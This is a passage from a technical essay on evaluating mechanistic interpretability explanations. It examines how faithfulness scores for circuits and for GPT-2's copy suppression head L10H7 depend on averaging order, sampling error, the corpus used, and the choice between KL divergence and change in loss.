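Studies of circuits have found that this finer variation is large. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the sentences about Mary and John. They measured the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remained when they ablated everything outside the circuit. This measure does not involve KL divergence.

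Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the model's, obtaining 87%. When Miller and colleagues divided for each prompt and then averaged, the percentages were substantially higher. For a few prompts, the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference, and the interquartile range across prompts was up to 50%. The circuit also scored consistently higher on sentences that begin "When John and Mary" than on sentences that begin "When Mary and John", where both continue with "John".

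Two invented prompts show how such numbers arise. On the first, the model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3, so the circuit recovers 75%. On the second, the model's difference is only 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, so the circuit recovers 10,000%. The average of the two percentages is about 5,000%. Dividing the circuit's average difference by the model's gives 2/2.005, or 99.8%, which looks nearly perfect although the circuit matches the model on neither prompt.

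With KL divergence, overshooting on one prompt cannot cancel undershooting on another. Extreme values would also lower an average of ratios for L10H7, whereas they raised the average for Miller and colleagues. But for both measures, the order of averaging matters, small denominators produce extreme percentages, and a good average can hide poor agreement on individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend evaluating circuits in both the average case and the worst case, which applies equally to a head.

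KL divergence itself varies widely from prompt to prompt, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. They tested published circuits for three tasks: the sentences about names, the Python documentation task (Docstring) and the task about the years of a war (Greater-Than). For each task, they drew 1,000 prompts and 1,000 corrupted prompts and ran the circuit on all one million pairs, using values from the corrupted prompt for everything outside the circuit. The table gives the divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's, in nats.

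| Circuit | Mean | Median | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 5.12 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 3.66 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 2.07 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The averages are high, probably in part because the corrupted prompts could differ from the originals in more than the names. In the names task, for example, the object and the place could also change. Conmy and colleagues, who paired prompts more closely, measured an average of only 0.44 nats for the names circuit.

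Some of the worst cases followed a pattern. In the names task, many involved a romantic object such as a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active in such sentences. In Docstring, seven of the ten worst cases shared one corrupted prompt, whose parameter "file" leaked into the circuit's predictions. The failures of the Greater-Than circuit were milder and easier to predict. They occurred when the original sentence allowed very few later years and the corrupted one allowed nearly all of them, and even in the ten worst cases the circuit's top prediction matched the model's.

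Patterns like the romantic objects are the main reason to look beyond an average. If kisses and necklaces are rare in a corpus, a circuit can fail on all of them with little effect on its average score.

### Sampling error

A corpus average is also an estimate, so another sample of OpenWebText would give slightly different values for both divergences. McDougall and colleagues report the 76.9% without a confidence interval.

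The two averages come from the same positions, so their errors partly cancel in the ratio. Let r_C and r_M be the standard errors of D_CSPA and D_MA, each as a fraction of its average, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors in the two averages. A linear approximation that Franz describes, often called the delta method, gives

standard error of the score ≈ (D_CSPA / D_MA) · √(r_C² + r_M² − 2ρ r_C r_M)

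Suppose r_C is 8%, r_M is 5% and ρ is 0.8. The square root is 0.05, the standard error is 0.231 × 0.05 = 0.012, and the 95% confidence interval for L10H7 is 76.9% plus or minus 2.3 percentage points. If the two averages came from separate samples, ρ would be zero and the interval would widen to plus or minus 4.3 points. Running both ablations on the same text is therefore worthwhile even apart from the compute it saves.

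The approximation works well when the denominator is known precisely. When it is not, Franz recommends Fieller's method, which finds all the ratios that are statistically compatible with the two averages. If the denominator is not significantly different from zero, the interval is unbounded, because arbitrarily large ratios are compatible with the data. That seems unlikely for a head as influential as L10H7 on a large corpus, but it could happen for a weak head on a small one.

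The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of a score without most of the formulas. A researcher draws many new samples from the original one, with replacement, and recomputes the score for each. In the invented example of 100 positions, about 37% of the new samples would leave out the single important position and score 0%. The rest would include it at least once and score 82% or more. A 95% interval would run from 0% to nearly 90%. The original score of 82% is this uncertain because almost all the evidence comes from one position.

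A quick way to check for this problem is to divide 1 by the sum of the squared weights. The result is an effective number of positions, which equals the actual number when all weights are equal. In the example, it is 1.2 rather than 100. Researchers could report this number alongside an effect-explained score.

This kind of concentration is a realistic worry for L10H7. Half of its benefit to the loss comes from 5% of positions, and only 57 of the 6,000 cases in the improved attention test had a divergence of at least 0.1 nats. If the cases were independent, other samples of 6,000 would typically contain between about 42 and 72 such cases, so their contribution to the average could easily change by a quarter.

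Positions in the same document are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be for the same number of independent tokens. For example, L10H7 may suppress "Adobe" dozens of times in an article about Adobe passwords. A bootstrap should therefore resample whole documents rather than single tokens. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso faced the same issue because their million combinations reused 1,000 prompts and 1,000 corrupted prompts. They conservatively treated the combinations as only 1,000 independent samples when judging the precision of their percentiles.

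Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also derived how many samples a researcher needs to bound a high percentile of the divergence. A slightly higher percentile of the sample, such as the 99.5th, can serve as an upper bound on the true 99th percentile. This bound is too low only if at least 99.5% of the sampled values fall below the true 99th percentile, when each has a 99% chance of doing so. The binomial distribution gives the probability of this happening. They calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough for 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the distribution. But a bound on the 99th percentile does not bound the average, because KL divergence has no upper limit and the top 1% of positions could account for most of the total.

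How large a sample the average needs depends on how much the effects vary. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured this variation in GPT-2 Small by replacing the signal on one connection between components at a time and recording the effect on each prompt. On narrow tasks such as Greater-Than, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. At that level, averaging over 2,500 independent prompts would give a standard error of 1% of the mean. In the invented sample of 100 positions, the standard deviation is nine times the mean, and the same precision would take over 800,000 positions. A head that acts strongly at a few places in ordinary text is probably closer to the invented sample than a connection studied on a template is.

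Méloux and colleagues then resampled the prompts 100 times and searched for a circuit in each new sample. Across their models and tasks, pairs of these circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561, meaning that the connections a pair shared made up, on average, 56% of all the connections in either circuit. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average index of 0.799. They recommend that researchers report this stability from at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

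Much of that instability comes from selection. A small change in an estimated effect can push a connection over the threshold for inclusion and so change the circuit. The test of L10H7 has no selection step. McDougall and colleagues fixed the head and the rules of CSPA before they computed the score, so resampling would change the percentage but not the explanation. The underlying variation between inputs remains, and reporting the range of the score over 100 resamples of documents would measure it with little compute.

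### Dependence on the corpus

A confidence interval covers only other samples from the same corpus. The 76.9% was measured on OpenWebText, and a different kind of text would change both the scores at individual positions and their weights. Suppose 90% of a corpus is prose, where a head's average mean-ablation divergence is 0.01 nats and its score is 80%. The other 10% is computer code, where the divergence is 0.05 nats and the score is 60%. Code then supplies 36% of the total weight, and the combined score is 73%. Doubling the amount of code would lower the score further, even though the head would be the same.

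Narrow text can also make a wrong explanation look right. On the sentences about Mary and John, the claim that L10H7 suppresses the name of the person receiving something would fit the head's behaviour well. On repeated sequences of random tokens, the head would instead seem to find a previous occurrence of the current token and lower the logit of the token that followed it, the opposite of what an induction head does. Earlier researchers had noticed heads that do this and called the behaviour anti-copying. McDougall and colleagues call it anti-induction.

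McDougall and colleagues suspected that both behaviours were copy suppression. They scored heads from several model families on the two kinds of text, and among heads with positive scores on both, the scores were strongly correlated. On this account, induction heads predict the repeated token and the copy suppression heads respond to that prediction, just as they do to the name movers' prediction of "Mary". A researcher with only one of the two datasets might have described L10H7 in terms of names or of repeated sequences. OpenWebText is varied enough that both descriptions would score badly on it, which is a strong argument for testing on broad text.

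Broad text has the opposite weakness, since one good score can cover several different mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing examples from two tasks and searching for a single circuit. One mixture combined addition with recalling which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting circuit recovered 92% of the logit difference on addition and 70% on the boxes. Circuits found on either task alone did about as well on their own task but failed on the other, scoring −17% and 12%. The single circuit's high scores did not show that it combined parts of two different mechanisms.

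The same thing can happen within what researchers regard as one task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks by changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another. Across three models and 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list recovered 93% of the logit difference on such questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

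Not every change in the text has such an effect. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task of copying a sequence of tokens fixed and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits they found for rare and common tokens contained different connections but generally worked on both kinds of token. In models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of the token groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small models to use two different rules, and their method detected that difference, so an insensitive test is unlikely to explain the negative result.

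Together the two studies suggest that the composition of a corpus matters most when it changes what the model has to do, such as how far back it must look, and less when it changes only the vocabulary. Both studies examined circuits found by search, whereas CSPA is a fixed explanation of one head. CSPA keeps only what the copy suppression hypothesis describes, so it cannot reach a high score by including a second mechanism, as a search can. The unexplained 23.1% could still be concentrated in one kind of text. Scoring news, dialogue and code separately, and reporting each group's D_MA with its percentage, would show whether it is.

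### Weaker heads in larger models

The result depends on the model as well as the text. McDougall and colleagues looked for copy suppression in the much larger Llama-2 models, using positions in OpenWebText where the model's top prediction already appeared in the context. They found heads that suppress such predictions, including L26H28 in the 7-billion-parameter model and L30H24 in the 13-billion-parameter one. But these heads had much smaller direct effects on the logits than the strongest heads in smaller models. McDougall and colleagues suggest that models with more heads divide the suppression among them.

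They measured these effects in logits, not KL divergence, but smaller logit effects would usually mean a much smaller denominator. KL divergence grows with the square of a small logit change, so a head that moves the logits a third as much as L10H7 would have about a ninth of its D_MA if it acted on equally likely words. If CSPA's divergence shrank in the same proportion, the score would not change. Any error that does not shrink, such as a fixed disturbance from the two edits or rounding in low-precision arithmetic, would take up a larger share of the total and lower the score.

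When many heads share a job, their separate baselines also add up to much less than their joint effect. Suppose ten heads each lower the logit of "love" by 0.1 in the three-token example. Deleting any one of them causes a divergence of 0.00106 nats, so the ten baselines sum to about 0.011. Deleting all ten raises the logit by 1 and causes a divergence of 0.116 nats, about eleven times that sum. Even if all ten heads scored high separately, each score would be a share of a very small effect, and the denominators would omit most of what the heads do together. For such a group, it would make more sense to apply the explanation to all the heads at once and divide by the divergence from mean-ablating them all.

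The choice of text matters here too. Some of the Llama-2 heads suppressed copies in ordinary text but not in repeated random sequences. On the sentences about names, the heads' direct effects were smaller still, and the heads no longer divided into those that promote the right name and those that suppress it. A search that used only those sentences could therefore miss copy suppression heads that are active in ordinary text.

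## KL divergence compared with change in loss

*MIB* points out that researchers use "faithfulness" to mean two things. Some ask whether a circuit helps the model do well at a task. Others want to find every component with a measurable effect, including those that make the model worse. Many studies mix the two, for example by searching for every influential component and then scoring the result by performance. *MIB* treats both as valid goals and has a summary score for each.

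The change in loss measures how much an attention head improves the model's predictions, while KL divergence measures how much the head changes them, for better or worse. Both measures are needed for head L10H7 because it sometimes suppresses the correct word, which makes the prediction worse.

### When the two measures agree

If token t comes next, an ablation raises the loss by log π(t) − log π′(t). KL divergence averages this quantity over the vocabulary using the clean probabilities π. Real text follows other probabilities, which nobody can observe directly. Call them ρ. The expected change in loss is the same average with ρ as the weights, and subtracting one average from the other gives

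expected loss change − D_KL(π‖π′) = Σₜ (ρ(t) − π(t)) · (log π(t) − log π′(t))

The right-hand side is zero if the model's probabilities are the true ones. Otherwise, it is positive when the ablation takes probability away from tokens the model already underestimates, and negative when it moves probability towards them. In terms of the logit changes δ, it equals E_π[δ] − E_ρ[δ].

In the three-token example, the clean model gives "love" a probability of 0.3, and deleting the head raises the logit of "love" by one. The KL divergence is 0.116 nats whatever word people write, but the expected change in loss depends on how often they write "love".

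| True probability of "love" | Expected change in loss | KL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.316 | 0.116 | 0.200 |
| 0.3 | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0 |
| 0.416 | 0 | 0.116 | −0.116 |
| 0.6 | −0.184 | 0.116 | −0.300 |

If people repeat "love" less often than the model expects, the KL divergence understates how useful the head is. If they repeat it 60% of the time, deleting the head improves the model.

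The difference between the expected change in loss and the KL divergence is proportional to the change in the logits, whereas KL divergence grows with the square of a small change. At a single position, an ablation that changes the logits slightly can therefore change the expected loss by much more than the KL divergence. Suppose the true probability of "love" is 0.2 and the ablation raises its logit by 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.001 nats and the expected change in loss is 0.011.

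GPT-2's probabilities are far from the true ones. Li and Janson note that larger models achieve a loss more than 1 nat lower than GPT-2's, so the average KL divergence from the true distribution to GPT-2's must be at least that large. Even so, the average KL divergence and the average change in loss over a corpus can match if the model's errors are unrelated to the ablation's effects, because positive and negative differences between the two measures then cancel across positions.

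Training gives some reason to expect that deleting the whole of L10H7 will increase the average loss by about as much as the average KL divergence. With the final normalisation held fixed, the average difference between the two equals the slope of the average loss as the head's direct output starts to fade towards its mean. Training adjusts the weights that set the head's strength, so by the end of training a slight change in that strength should barely affect the loss. Apart from the head's small indirect effect, the slope should therefore be near zero. This argument does not extend to CSPA, which deletes pieces of the head that training could not have strengthened or weakened separately.

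McDougall and colleagues concluded from their ablations of direct and indirect paths that KL divergence is correlated with the increase in loss. They compared only a few ablations, so the evidence is thin. Their follow-up experiment with L11H10 was an exception to the correlation, because the loss changed by 0.0008 nats while the KL divergence hardly changed. By the identity above, nearly all of that change in loss must have come from the difference term.

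### Improbable tokens that turn out to be right

McDougall and colleagues name a weakness of KL divergence, which is that it is insensitive to correct but very improbable tokens. This insensitivity can be extreme at a single position.

Suppose the clean model gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the head has lowered its logit by one. Deleting the head raises the logit by one, and the KL divergence is

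log(1 + 0.0001 × (e − 1)) − 0.0001 ≈ 0.00007 nats

If that token comes next, the loss falls by almost exactly 1 nat, about 14,000 times the KL divergence.

How much this weakness matters on average depends on how often the token comes next. If it appears once in 10,000 such positions, as the model predicts, deleting the head raises the expected loss by 0.00007 nats, which equals the KL divergence. The loss falls by 1 nat when the token appears and rises by 0.00017 nats otherwise. But if the token appears once in 100 positions, deleting the head lowers the expected loss by 0.0098 nats, while the KL divergence is still 0.00007. The weakness is therefore serious only where the model badly underestimates a token's probability and the head affects that token's logit.

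CSPA probably deletes such effects, because its QK edit usually discards the suppression of an improbable word. McDougall and colleagues expect this to lower the share of the loss effect that CSPA explains, but not the share of the KL divergence. The edit keeps some of these effects because its 5% cut-off is relative.

### The scores for L10H7 under each measure

McDougall and colleagues computed two scores from the loss, both with the same form as the effect-explained ratio. Let L be the clean model's loss at a position, and L_CSPA and L_MA the losses under CSPA and mean ablation. The net score compares average changes in loss:

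1 − mean(L_CSPA − L) / mean(L_MA − L)

The absolute score ignores the direction of each change:

1 − mean|L_CSPA − L| / mean|L_MA − L|

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Net change in loss | 82% |
| Absolute change in loss | 45% |
| Absolute change in loss, in the most extreme 1% of positions | 73.3% |

The paper says that the loss results "appear worse" than the KL results, and cites this as evidence that improbable correct tokens affect the score to some extent. But only the absolute loss score is worse, since the net loss score is higher than the KL score.

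### How helpful and harmful cases cancel

The net score adds up changes in loss with their signs, so an explanation can be wrong in both directions and still score well. In an invented example with two positions, mean ablation raises the loss by 0.4 nats at the first and CSPA raises it by 0.1. At the second, mean ablation lowers the loss by 0.3 and CSPA lowers it by 0.1. CSPA's two errors cancel, so the net score is 100% even though CSPA changed the predictions at both positions. The absolute score is 1 − 0.2/0.7, or 71%.

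This matters for L10H7 because the head harms almost as many completions as it helps. McDougall and colleagues plotted the change in loss under both ablations and were surprised to find the plot nearly symmetrical around zero. On a random sample of OpenWebText, most heads in layers 9 to 11 had a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions. Two heads, L8H10 and L9H5, were harmful on most completions, though their average effect was beneficial.

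A head can lower the loss on average and still raise it this often because the token it suppresses sometimes does come next. If the clean probabilities in the three-token example are correct, "love" comes next 30% of the time, and suppressing it then raises the loss by 0.584 nats. The other 70% of the time, suppressing it lowers the loss by 0.416 nats. The loss falls by 0.116 nats on average, but the average size of the change, ignoring its sign, is 0.466 nats, about four times as large.

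McDougall and colleagues also found that L10H7 stands out among the model's heads because it makes predictions less concentrated on a few tokens, while most heads make them more concentrated. One theory they offer is that such heads form to limit overconfidence, since extra confidence in a nearly certain prediction lowers the loss only slightly when the prediction is right but raises it a lot when it is wrong. They separate this theory from their account of what the head does, and they do not claim to know why it formed.

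The net score also depends on what people write, even when the explanation and the head are unchanged. The table shows this for an explanation that keeps half the suppression of "love" and has a KL score of 76%.

| True probability of "love" | Loss change, head deleted | Loss change, half kept | Net loss score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.316 | 0.128 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 76% |
| 0.4 | 0.016 | −0.022 | 241% |

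In the last row, the half-strength head predicts better than the original, so the score goes above 100%. A KL score cannot exceed 100%.

For L10H7, CSPA leaves 18% of the head's net effect on loss and 23.1% of its KL divergence unexplained. What CSPA deletes therefore reduces loss only about 78% as much per nat of KL divergence as the whole head does. This may mean that copy suppression is the more useful part of the head.

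The gap between 82% and 76.9% could also be noise. The change in loss that CSPA causes had a standard deviation of roughly 0.08 nats, judging by the axes of McDougall and colleagues' plot, which extend to one standard deviation. Mean-ablating the direct effect raised the average loss by only 0.0102 nats. With this much variation, reducing the net score's standard error to 2.5 percentage points would take about 100,000 independent positions, even ignoring error in the baseline.

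### Why the absolute score is so much lower

The absolute score of 45% looks like a serious challenge to the 76.9%, but much of the gap follows from the way the two measures scale. McDougall and colleagues do not make this argument; it follows from the small-change approximation. If the next token follows the clean distribution, the change in loss has an average equal to the KL divergence and a variance of Var_π(δ), which is about twice the KL divergence. The typical size of a change in loss is therefore

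√(2 · D_KL)

A divergence of 0.001 nats, for example, goes with a typical change in loss of 0.045 nats in one direction or the other.

An explanation that leaves 23.1% of the KL divergence at every position would leave about √0.231, or 48%, of the absolute change in loss, and so would score about 52% on absolute loss. The half-suppression example fits this pattern, with a KL score of 76% and an absolute loss score of 53%. So even without any improbable tokens, we would expect a KL score of 76.9% to correspond to an absolute loss score of about 50%.

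The remaining gap, from 52% to 45%, probably comes from how the measures weight positions. KL divergence gives most of the weight to positions where the head has a large effect. Absolute loss gives more weight to the many positions where the effect is small, because the square root shrinks large values more than small ones. In the invented sample with 99 weak positions and one strong one, the strong position has 91% of the weight under KL divergence and about a quarter under absolute loss. CSPA explains L10H7's small effects less well than its large ones, so extra weight on small effects lowers its score.

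McDougall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They group positions by how much the loss changes, and in the most extreme 1% the absolute score rises to 73.3%. They attribute the poor overall score to the many cases where the head is not very useful.

The low absolute score is therefore weak evidence about improbable tokens. McDougall and colleagues also observe that positions with a KL divergence near zero and a sizeable change in loss are more common than the reverse. This is not decisive either, because the square-root relation predicts the same pattern for tokens of any probability. A better test would sort positions by the clean probability of the actual next token and measure how much of CSPA's error in loss comes from the positions where that probability is lowest.

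The absolute score is also more comparable to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' scores for induction heads, because they too measured absolute changes in loss. Their best explanation scored 73.5%, well above the 45% for L10H7, though the baselines still differ.

### Fidelity to the model or to the labels

KL divergence compares the altered model's predictions with the original model's, while loss compares them with the labels, which for a language model are the tokens that actually came next. Li and Janson chose the original model's predictions as the standard in their work on optimal ablation. They illustrate the difference with a model that computes a nearly optimal answer and then adds noise, which changes its predictions but makes them neither better nor worse on average. A description of only the nearly optimal part is a satisfactory account of the model when judged against the labels,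 but is incomplete when judged against the model's own predictions because it leaves out the noise.

The choice between KL divergence and change in loss depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who wants to know why a model performs well can ignore noise that does not affect performance, but someone who wants to predict what the model will do, including its mistakes, needs to explain that noise too. The copy suppression account of L10H7 serves the second purpose.

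Li and Janson's first practical reason for using the model's predictions is that this requires fewer samples. A long passage almost never occurs twice, so the data contain only one observed next token (the label) for each context, whereas the clean model gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Even a researcher who ultimately cares about the labels might do better using the model's probabilities, if they are close enough to the true ones.

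In the plot of CSPA's effects, the change in loss had a standard deviation of roughly 0.08 nats, around ten times that of the KL divergence (about 0.007 nats). Estimating the average change in loss to within a given number of nats therefore takes about a hundred times as many positions as estimating the average KL divergence.

A larger language model could provide better estimates of the true probabilities than either a single observed token or the model under study. Li and Janson suggest using one in future work, but note that researchers studying the most capable model available would have no better model.

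Their most important reason is that an explanation can achieve a lower loss than the model it is meant to explain. A model must handle many kinds of text, and may give up some accuracy on one task to do better on others. A search that minimises the loss on that one task can drop the components responsible for this compromise. The resulting circuit does the task better than the model but misdescribes how the model does it. KL divergence compares the circuit's predictions with the model's own, so the circuit cannot score better than the model. This favours keeping components that make an answer less likely, such as L10H7 in the sentences about Mary and John.

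A small KL divergence still does not guarantee that an altered model gives the same answers. In the three-token example, raising the logit of "love" by 0.6 causes a divergence of only 0.040 nats but makes "love" the top prediction instead of "war". Lowering it by 2 causes a larger divergence, 0.300 nats, but leaves "war" as the top prediction.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, measured how often such disagreements affect the choice between circuits. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that four search methods had found for four tasks. For each pair, they checked whether the circuit with the lower KL divergence on one set of prompts also gave better answers on another set. On three tasks, an answer counted as better if it matched the full model's, even when the full model was wrong. On the fourth, which was about the years of a war, any year later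 than the starting year counted. The circuit with the lower KL divergence gave worse answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

Many of these reversals may involve circuits that are nearly tied. In a separate test, Geng and colleagues generated variants of known circuits by swapping some of their components for an equal number from outside the circuit, then filled the missing connections with signals from other prompts. Choosing by KL divergence gave the worse of two variants in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs, and the average drop in performance ranged from 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points, depending on the task. They also found reversals when they used the logit difference or a difference in probabilities, so switching to a task score does not remove the problem.

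### Loss recovered in causal scrubbing

An earlier score built from the loss has the same form as the effect-explained ratio. Redwood Research introduced it in 2022 with causal scrubbing, its systematic replacement test. The score places the scrubbed model's loss on a scale between two reference points:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_scrubbed − L_model) / (L_random − L_model)

L_random is the model's loss after the researchers shuffle the correct labels among the inputs. A score of 100% means the scrubbed model has the same average loss as the original.

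Redwood Research tested three claims about how a small transformer decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced, including which heads carry the result to the output and what each of them checks. Two pairs of claims recovered 88% and 84% of the loss, and all three together recovered 72%. The score fell because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements.

A baseline with shuffled labels is easy to beat when the model is confident, because confident mistakes greatly increase its loss. For example, a classifier that gives the correct one of two equally common labels a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of 0.01 nats, and shuffling the labels would raise it to 2.31. A rule that always gives each label 50% has a loss of 0.69, so it would score 70% on a scale from the shuffled loss (0%) to the original loss (100%), while explaining nothing about the classifier.

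A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, uses a baseline much closer to the one for L10H7. It studies two induction heads in a small two-layer language model, on text that ends in tokens for which induction is often useful. The model's loss on this text was 0.160. Replacing the two heads' outputs with their outputs on other text raised the loss to 0.213, and the researchers scored each hypothesis by the share of this 0.053 increase that it prevented. They paired each text with one other text and kept the same pairs in every experiment to reduce noise in the comparisons.

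The standard account of induction recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. Letting the heads use more information, including the last three tokens instead of one, raised the score to 76%. Leaving several first-layer heads unrestricted raised it to 91%, but made the hypothesis less specific about how the model works. A more specific version, which required some of those heads to act as though they attended only to the current token, recovered 86%.

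All of these are net scores, so helpful and harmful errors can cancel. Redwood Research describes a related failure that involves heads like L10H7. A model may combine a rule of thumb that does not always apply with other components that restrain it. On inputs where the rule does apply, those components only make the predictions worse. A hypothesis that ignores them can then recover the full loss, because the rule performs better without them, and the researcher may never notice the omission. KL divergence from the original model would reveal it wherever removing the restraining components changed the predictions.

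One of the method's developers later wrote that he regretted thinking he could interpret its scores. He could not tell whether an explanation that scored 20% or 50% was basically wrong or mostly right but missing minor factors. He would have been inclined to think an explanation that scored 95% was basically correct.

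## Whether a high score shows that the explanation is right

A score of 95% does not by itself show that an explanation is basically correct, because an ablation that removes nothing scores 100%. Concluding from a high effect-explained score that an explanation captures what the component does requires assuming that the ablation keeps only what the explanation describes. The score measures only how close the altered model's predictions are to the original's, not how much the ablation kept. Even if the assumption holds and the predictions are close, a different explanation might lead to the same predictions.

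### How much the ablation keeps

Suppose someone explains attention head L10H7 by saying that it does whatever its weights make it do. An ablation that preserves this behaviour leaves the head unchanged and scores 100%, but the explanation is uninformative. Real tests are less extreme, but they can still preserve more of a head's behaviour than the explanation describes.

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared a strict and a lenient test of circuits, which in their work are lists of connections between components. In the strict test, only the listed connections carry their original signals. In the lenient test, which they describe as more common, a component with even one listed connection keeps all its outgoing connections. The lenient test raised the measured accuracy of the same circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

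CSPA, the ablation that preserves only copy suppression, keeps contributions from 5% of the source tokens at each position, and only one of the 768 dimensions of each contribution. Keeping the same amount at random would score very little, so the amount kept cannot account for CSPA's score of 76.9%. In the small-change approximation, a random 5% of source tokens would score about 5% if their effects on the logits were unrelated, and about 10% if they all pushed the logits the same way. Keeping one random direction of each contribution would score about 0.1% if all directions affected the predictions equally.

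Random selections are easy to beat, however. A harder control would keep 5% of source tokens chosen based on a rival hypothesis, such as the most frequent words in the passage. Another would project each contribution onto the unembedding vector of a different nearby word. If these versions scored almost as well as CSPA, the score would depend little on the particular words and directions in the copy suppression hypothesis.

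CSPA also copies from the unaltered head how strongly it acts on each word, which the copy suppression account does not predict. In a 400-token passage, it copies up to 20 of these strengths per position, one for each surviving source token. For comparison, the head's whole output has only 64 independent dimensions. Many of the strengths are probably close to zero, however, and McDougall and colleagues did not fit any of them to raise the score.

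### The same ablation on other heads

An explanation of L10H7 should fit L10H7 better than heads that do something else. McDougall and colleagues checked this by applying CSPA to every head in layers 9 to 11. They used one version that keeps only reductions in the source token's logit, as in the main test, and another that also keeps increases. L10H7 scored higher than all the other heads, but the QK and OV edits also recovered more than 50% of the KL divergence for many of those heads.

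This makes the separate scores for the two edits less impressive than they look. The QK edit's 95.2% for L10H7 may not show that the head attends to words because the model is about to predict them, since many late heads may attend to such words for other reasons. A head that copies names, for example, attends to names whose logits earlier heads may already have raised. A copying head can also score well on the OV edit in the version that keeps increases, because copying raises the source token's logit and that version preserves the rise. McDougall and colleagues expected a stricter restriction on the QK circuit to score lower for other heads, and said that experiments on this were still under way.

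One way to take a control into account is to rescale the score so that the control's own score counts as zero:

corrected score = (s − b) / (1 − b)

Here s is the original score and b is the control's score. If a typical other head scored 50% on each edit, L10H7's scores of 95.2% and 81.1% would become 90% and 62%.

The correction can change a comparison between models. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) studied heads that lower the probability of an answer when a "not" appears in the question. It restored the outputs of five such heads to their values on the question without the "not", and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards the original answer. On a normalised scale, the shift was 21.4% in Gemma 3 12B and 29.5% in the smaller Gemma 3 4B. Restoring random heads produced shifts of 2.1% and 12.0%. After correction, the two scores are almost the same,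 19.7% and 19.9%, so the heads no longer seem to matter more in the smaller model.

### When the head acts

CSPA reuses the head's real attention weights, so it cannot test whether the explanation predicts them. McDougall and colleagues also ran a stricter test that recomputes those weights from the model's predictions. The simple version of this test recovered only 25% of the KL divergence, and an improved version with learned scaling factors and constants recovered 61%.

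Both figures are well below CSPA's 76.9%, even though the stricter test, unlike CSPA, doesn't limit what the head writes. The QK edit doesn't either, so it is a closer comparison, and it scores 95.2%. It uses the model's prediction only to decide which source tokens may contribute, while the stricter test also uses it to decide how strongly each one contributes. In the small-change approximation, the typical logit error is 22% of the mean-ablation error under the QK edit, 87% under the simple version of the stricter test and 62% under the improved one. Knowing what the model predicts therefore helps narrow down which words L10H7 might suppress, but isn't enough to tell reliably when it will suppress them or by how much.

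McDougall and colleagues interpret the gap in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They say that the 61% "clearly shows that L10H7 has other important functions". But because 39 of the 57 worst failures involved capitalised words, they also infer that the head was still suppressing copies in those cases. The capitalisation pattern favours the second interpretation, although the 57 cases are less than 1% of the 6,000 tested and do not show what causes the many smaller errors.

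Other experiments in the paper also suggest that the head has one function but uses more than one signal to perform it. At positions where L10H7 was most useful, McDougall and colleagues split its query input into the part along the attended token's unembedding vector (the prediction) and the perpendicular remainder, then recomputed the head's attention from each part separately. If the head also had a second, unrelated function, the remainder alone should often have been enough to sustain its attention. This was rare, and the remainder tended to matter in the same places as the prediction.

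On the sentences about Mary and John, both parts of the signal come mainly from the name movers. The remainder contributed slightly more than the prediction to L10H7's preference for attending to "Mary" over the repeated name. The prediction still has a causal role. When the researchers amplified only the part of one name mover's output that lies along the unembedding vector of the correct name, L10H7 and L11H10 attended to that name more. McDougall and colleagues do not know what the remainder represents.

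### Different mechanisms with the same predictions

L10H7 might respond only to the prediction of "Mary", or partly to a separate signal that the name movers write alongside it. If the two signals usually occur together in ordinary text, an ablation that copies the head's attention weights will score the same whichever explanation is right. The amplification experiment could distinguish the two explanations because it changed one signal but not the other.

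*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a similar ambiguity in very small models, where it found pairs of heads that attend to the same tokens, with one head copying them and the other suppressing them. This looks like copy suppression in GPT-2, but the two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head never receives the copying head's output and cannot be reacting to it. The paper concludes that suppression in these models makes small adjustments to the dominant copying head, which partly conflicts with one hypothesis about the purpose of copy suppression in GPT-2.

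Researchers can count the alternative explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found many circuits that reproduced a small network's behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each one. Some of these interpretations attributed different algorithms to the same network, and a perfect score would not have helped anyone choose between them.

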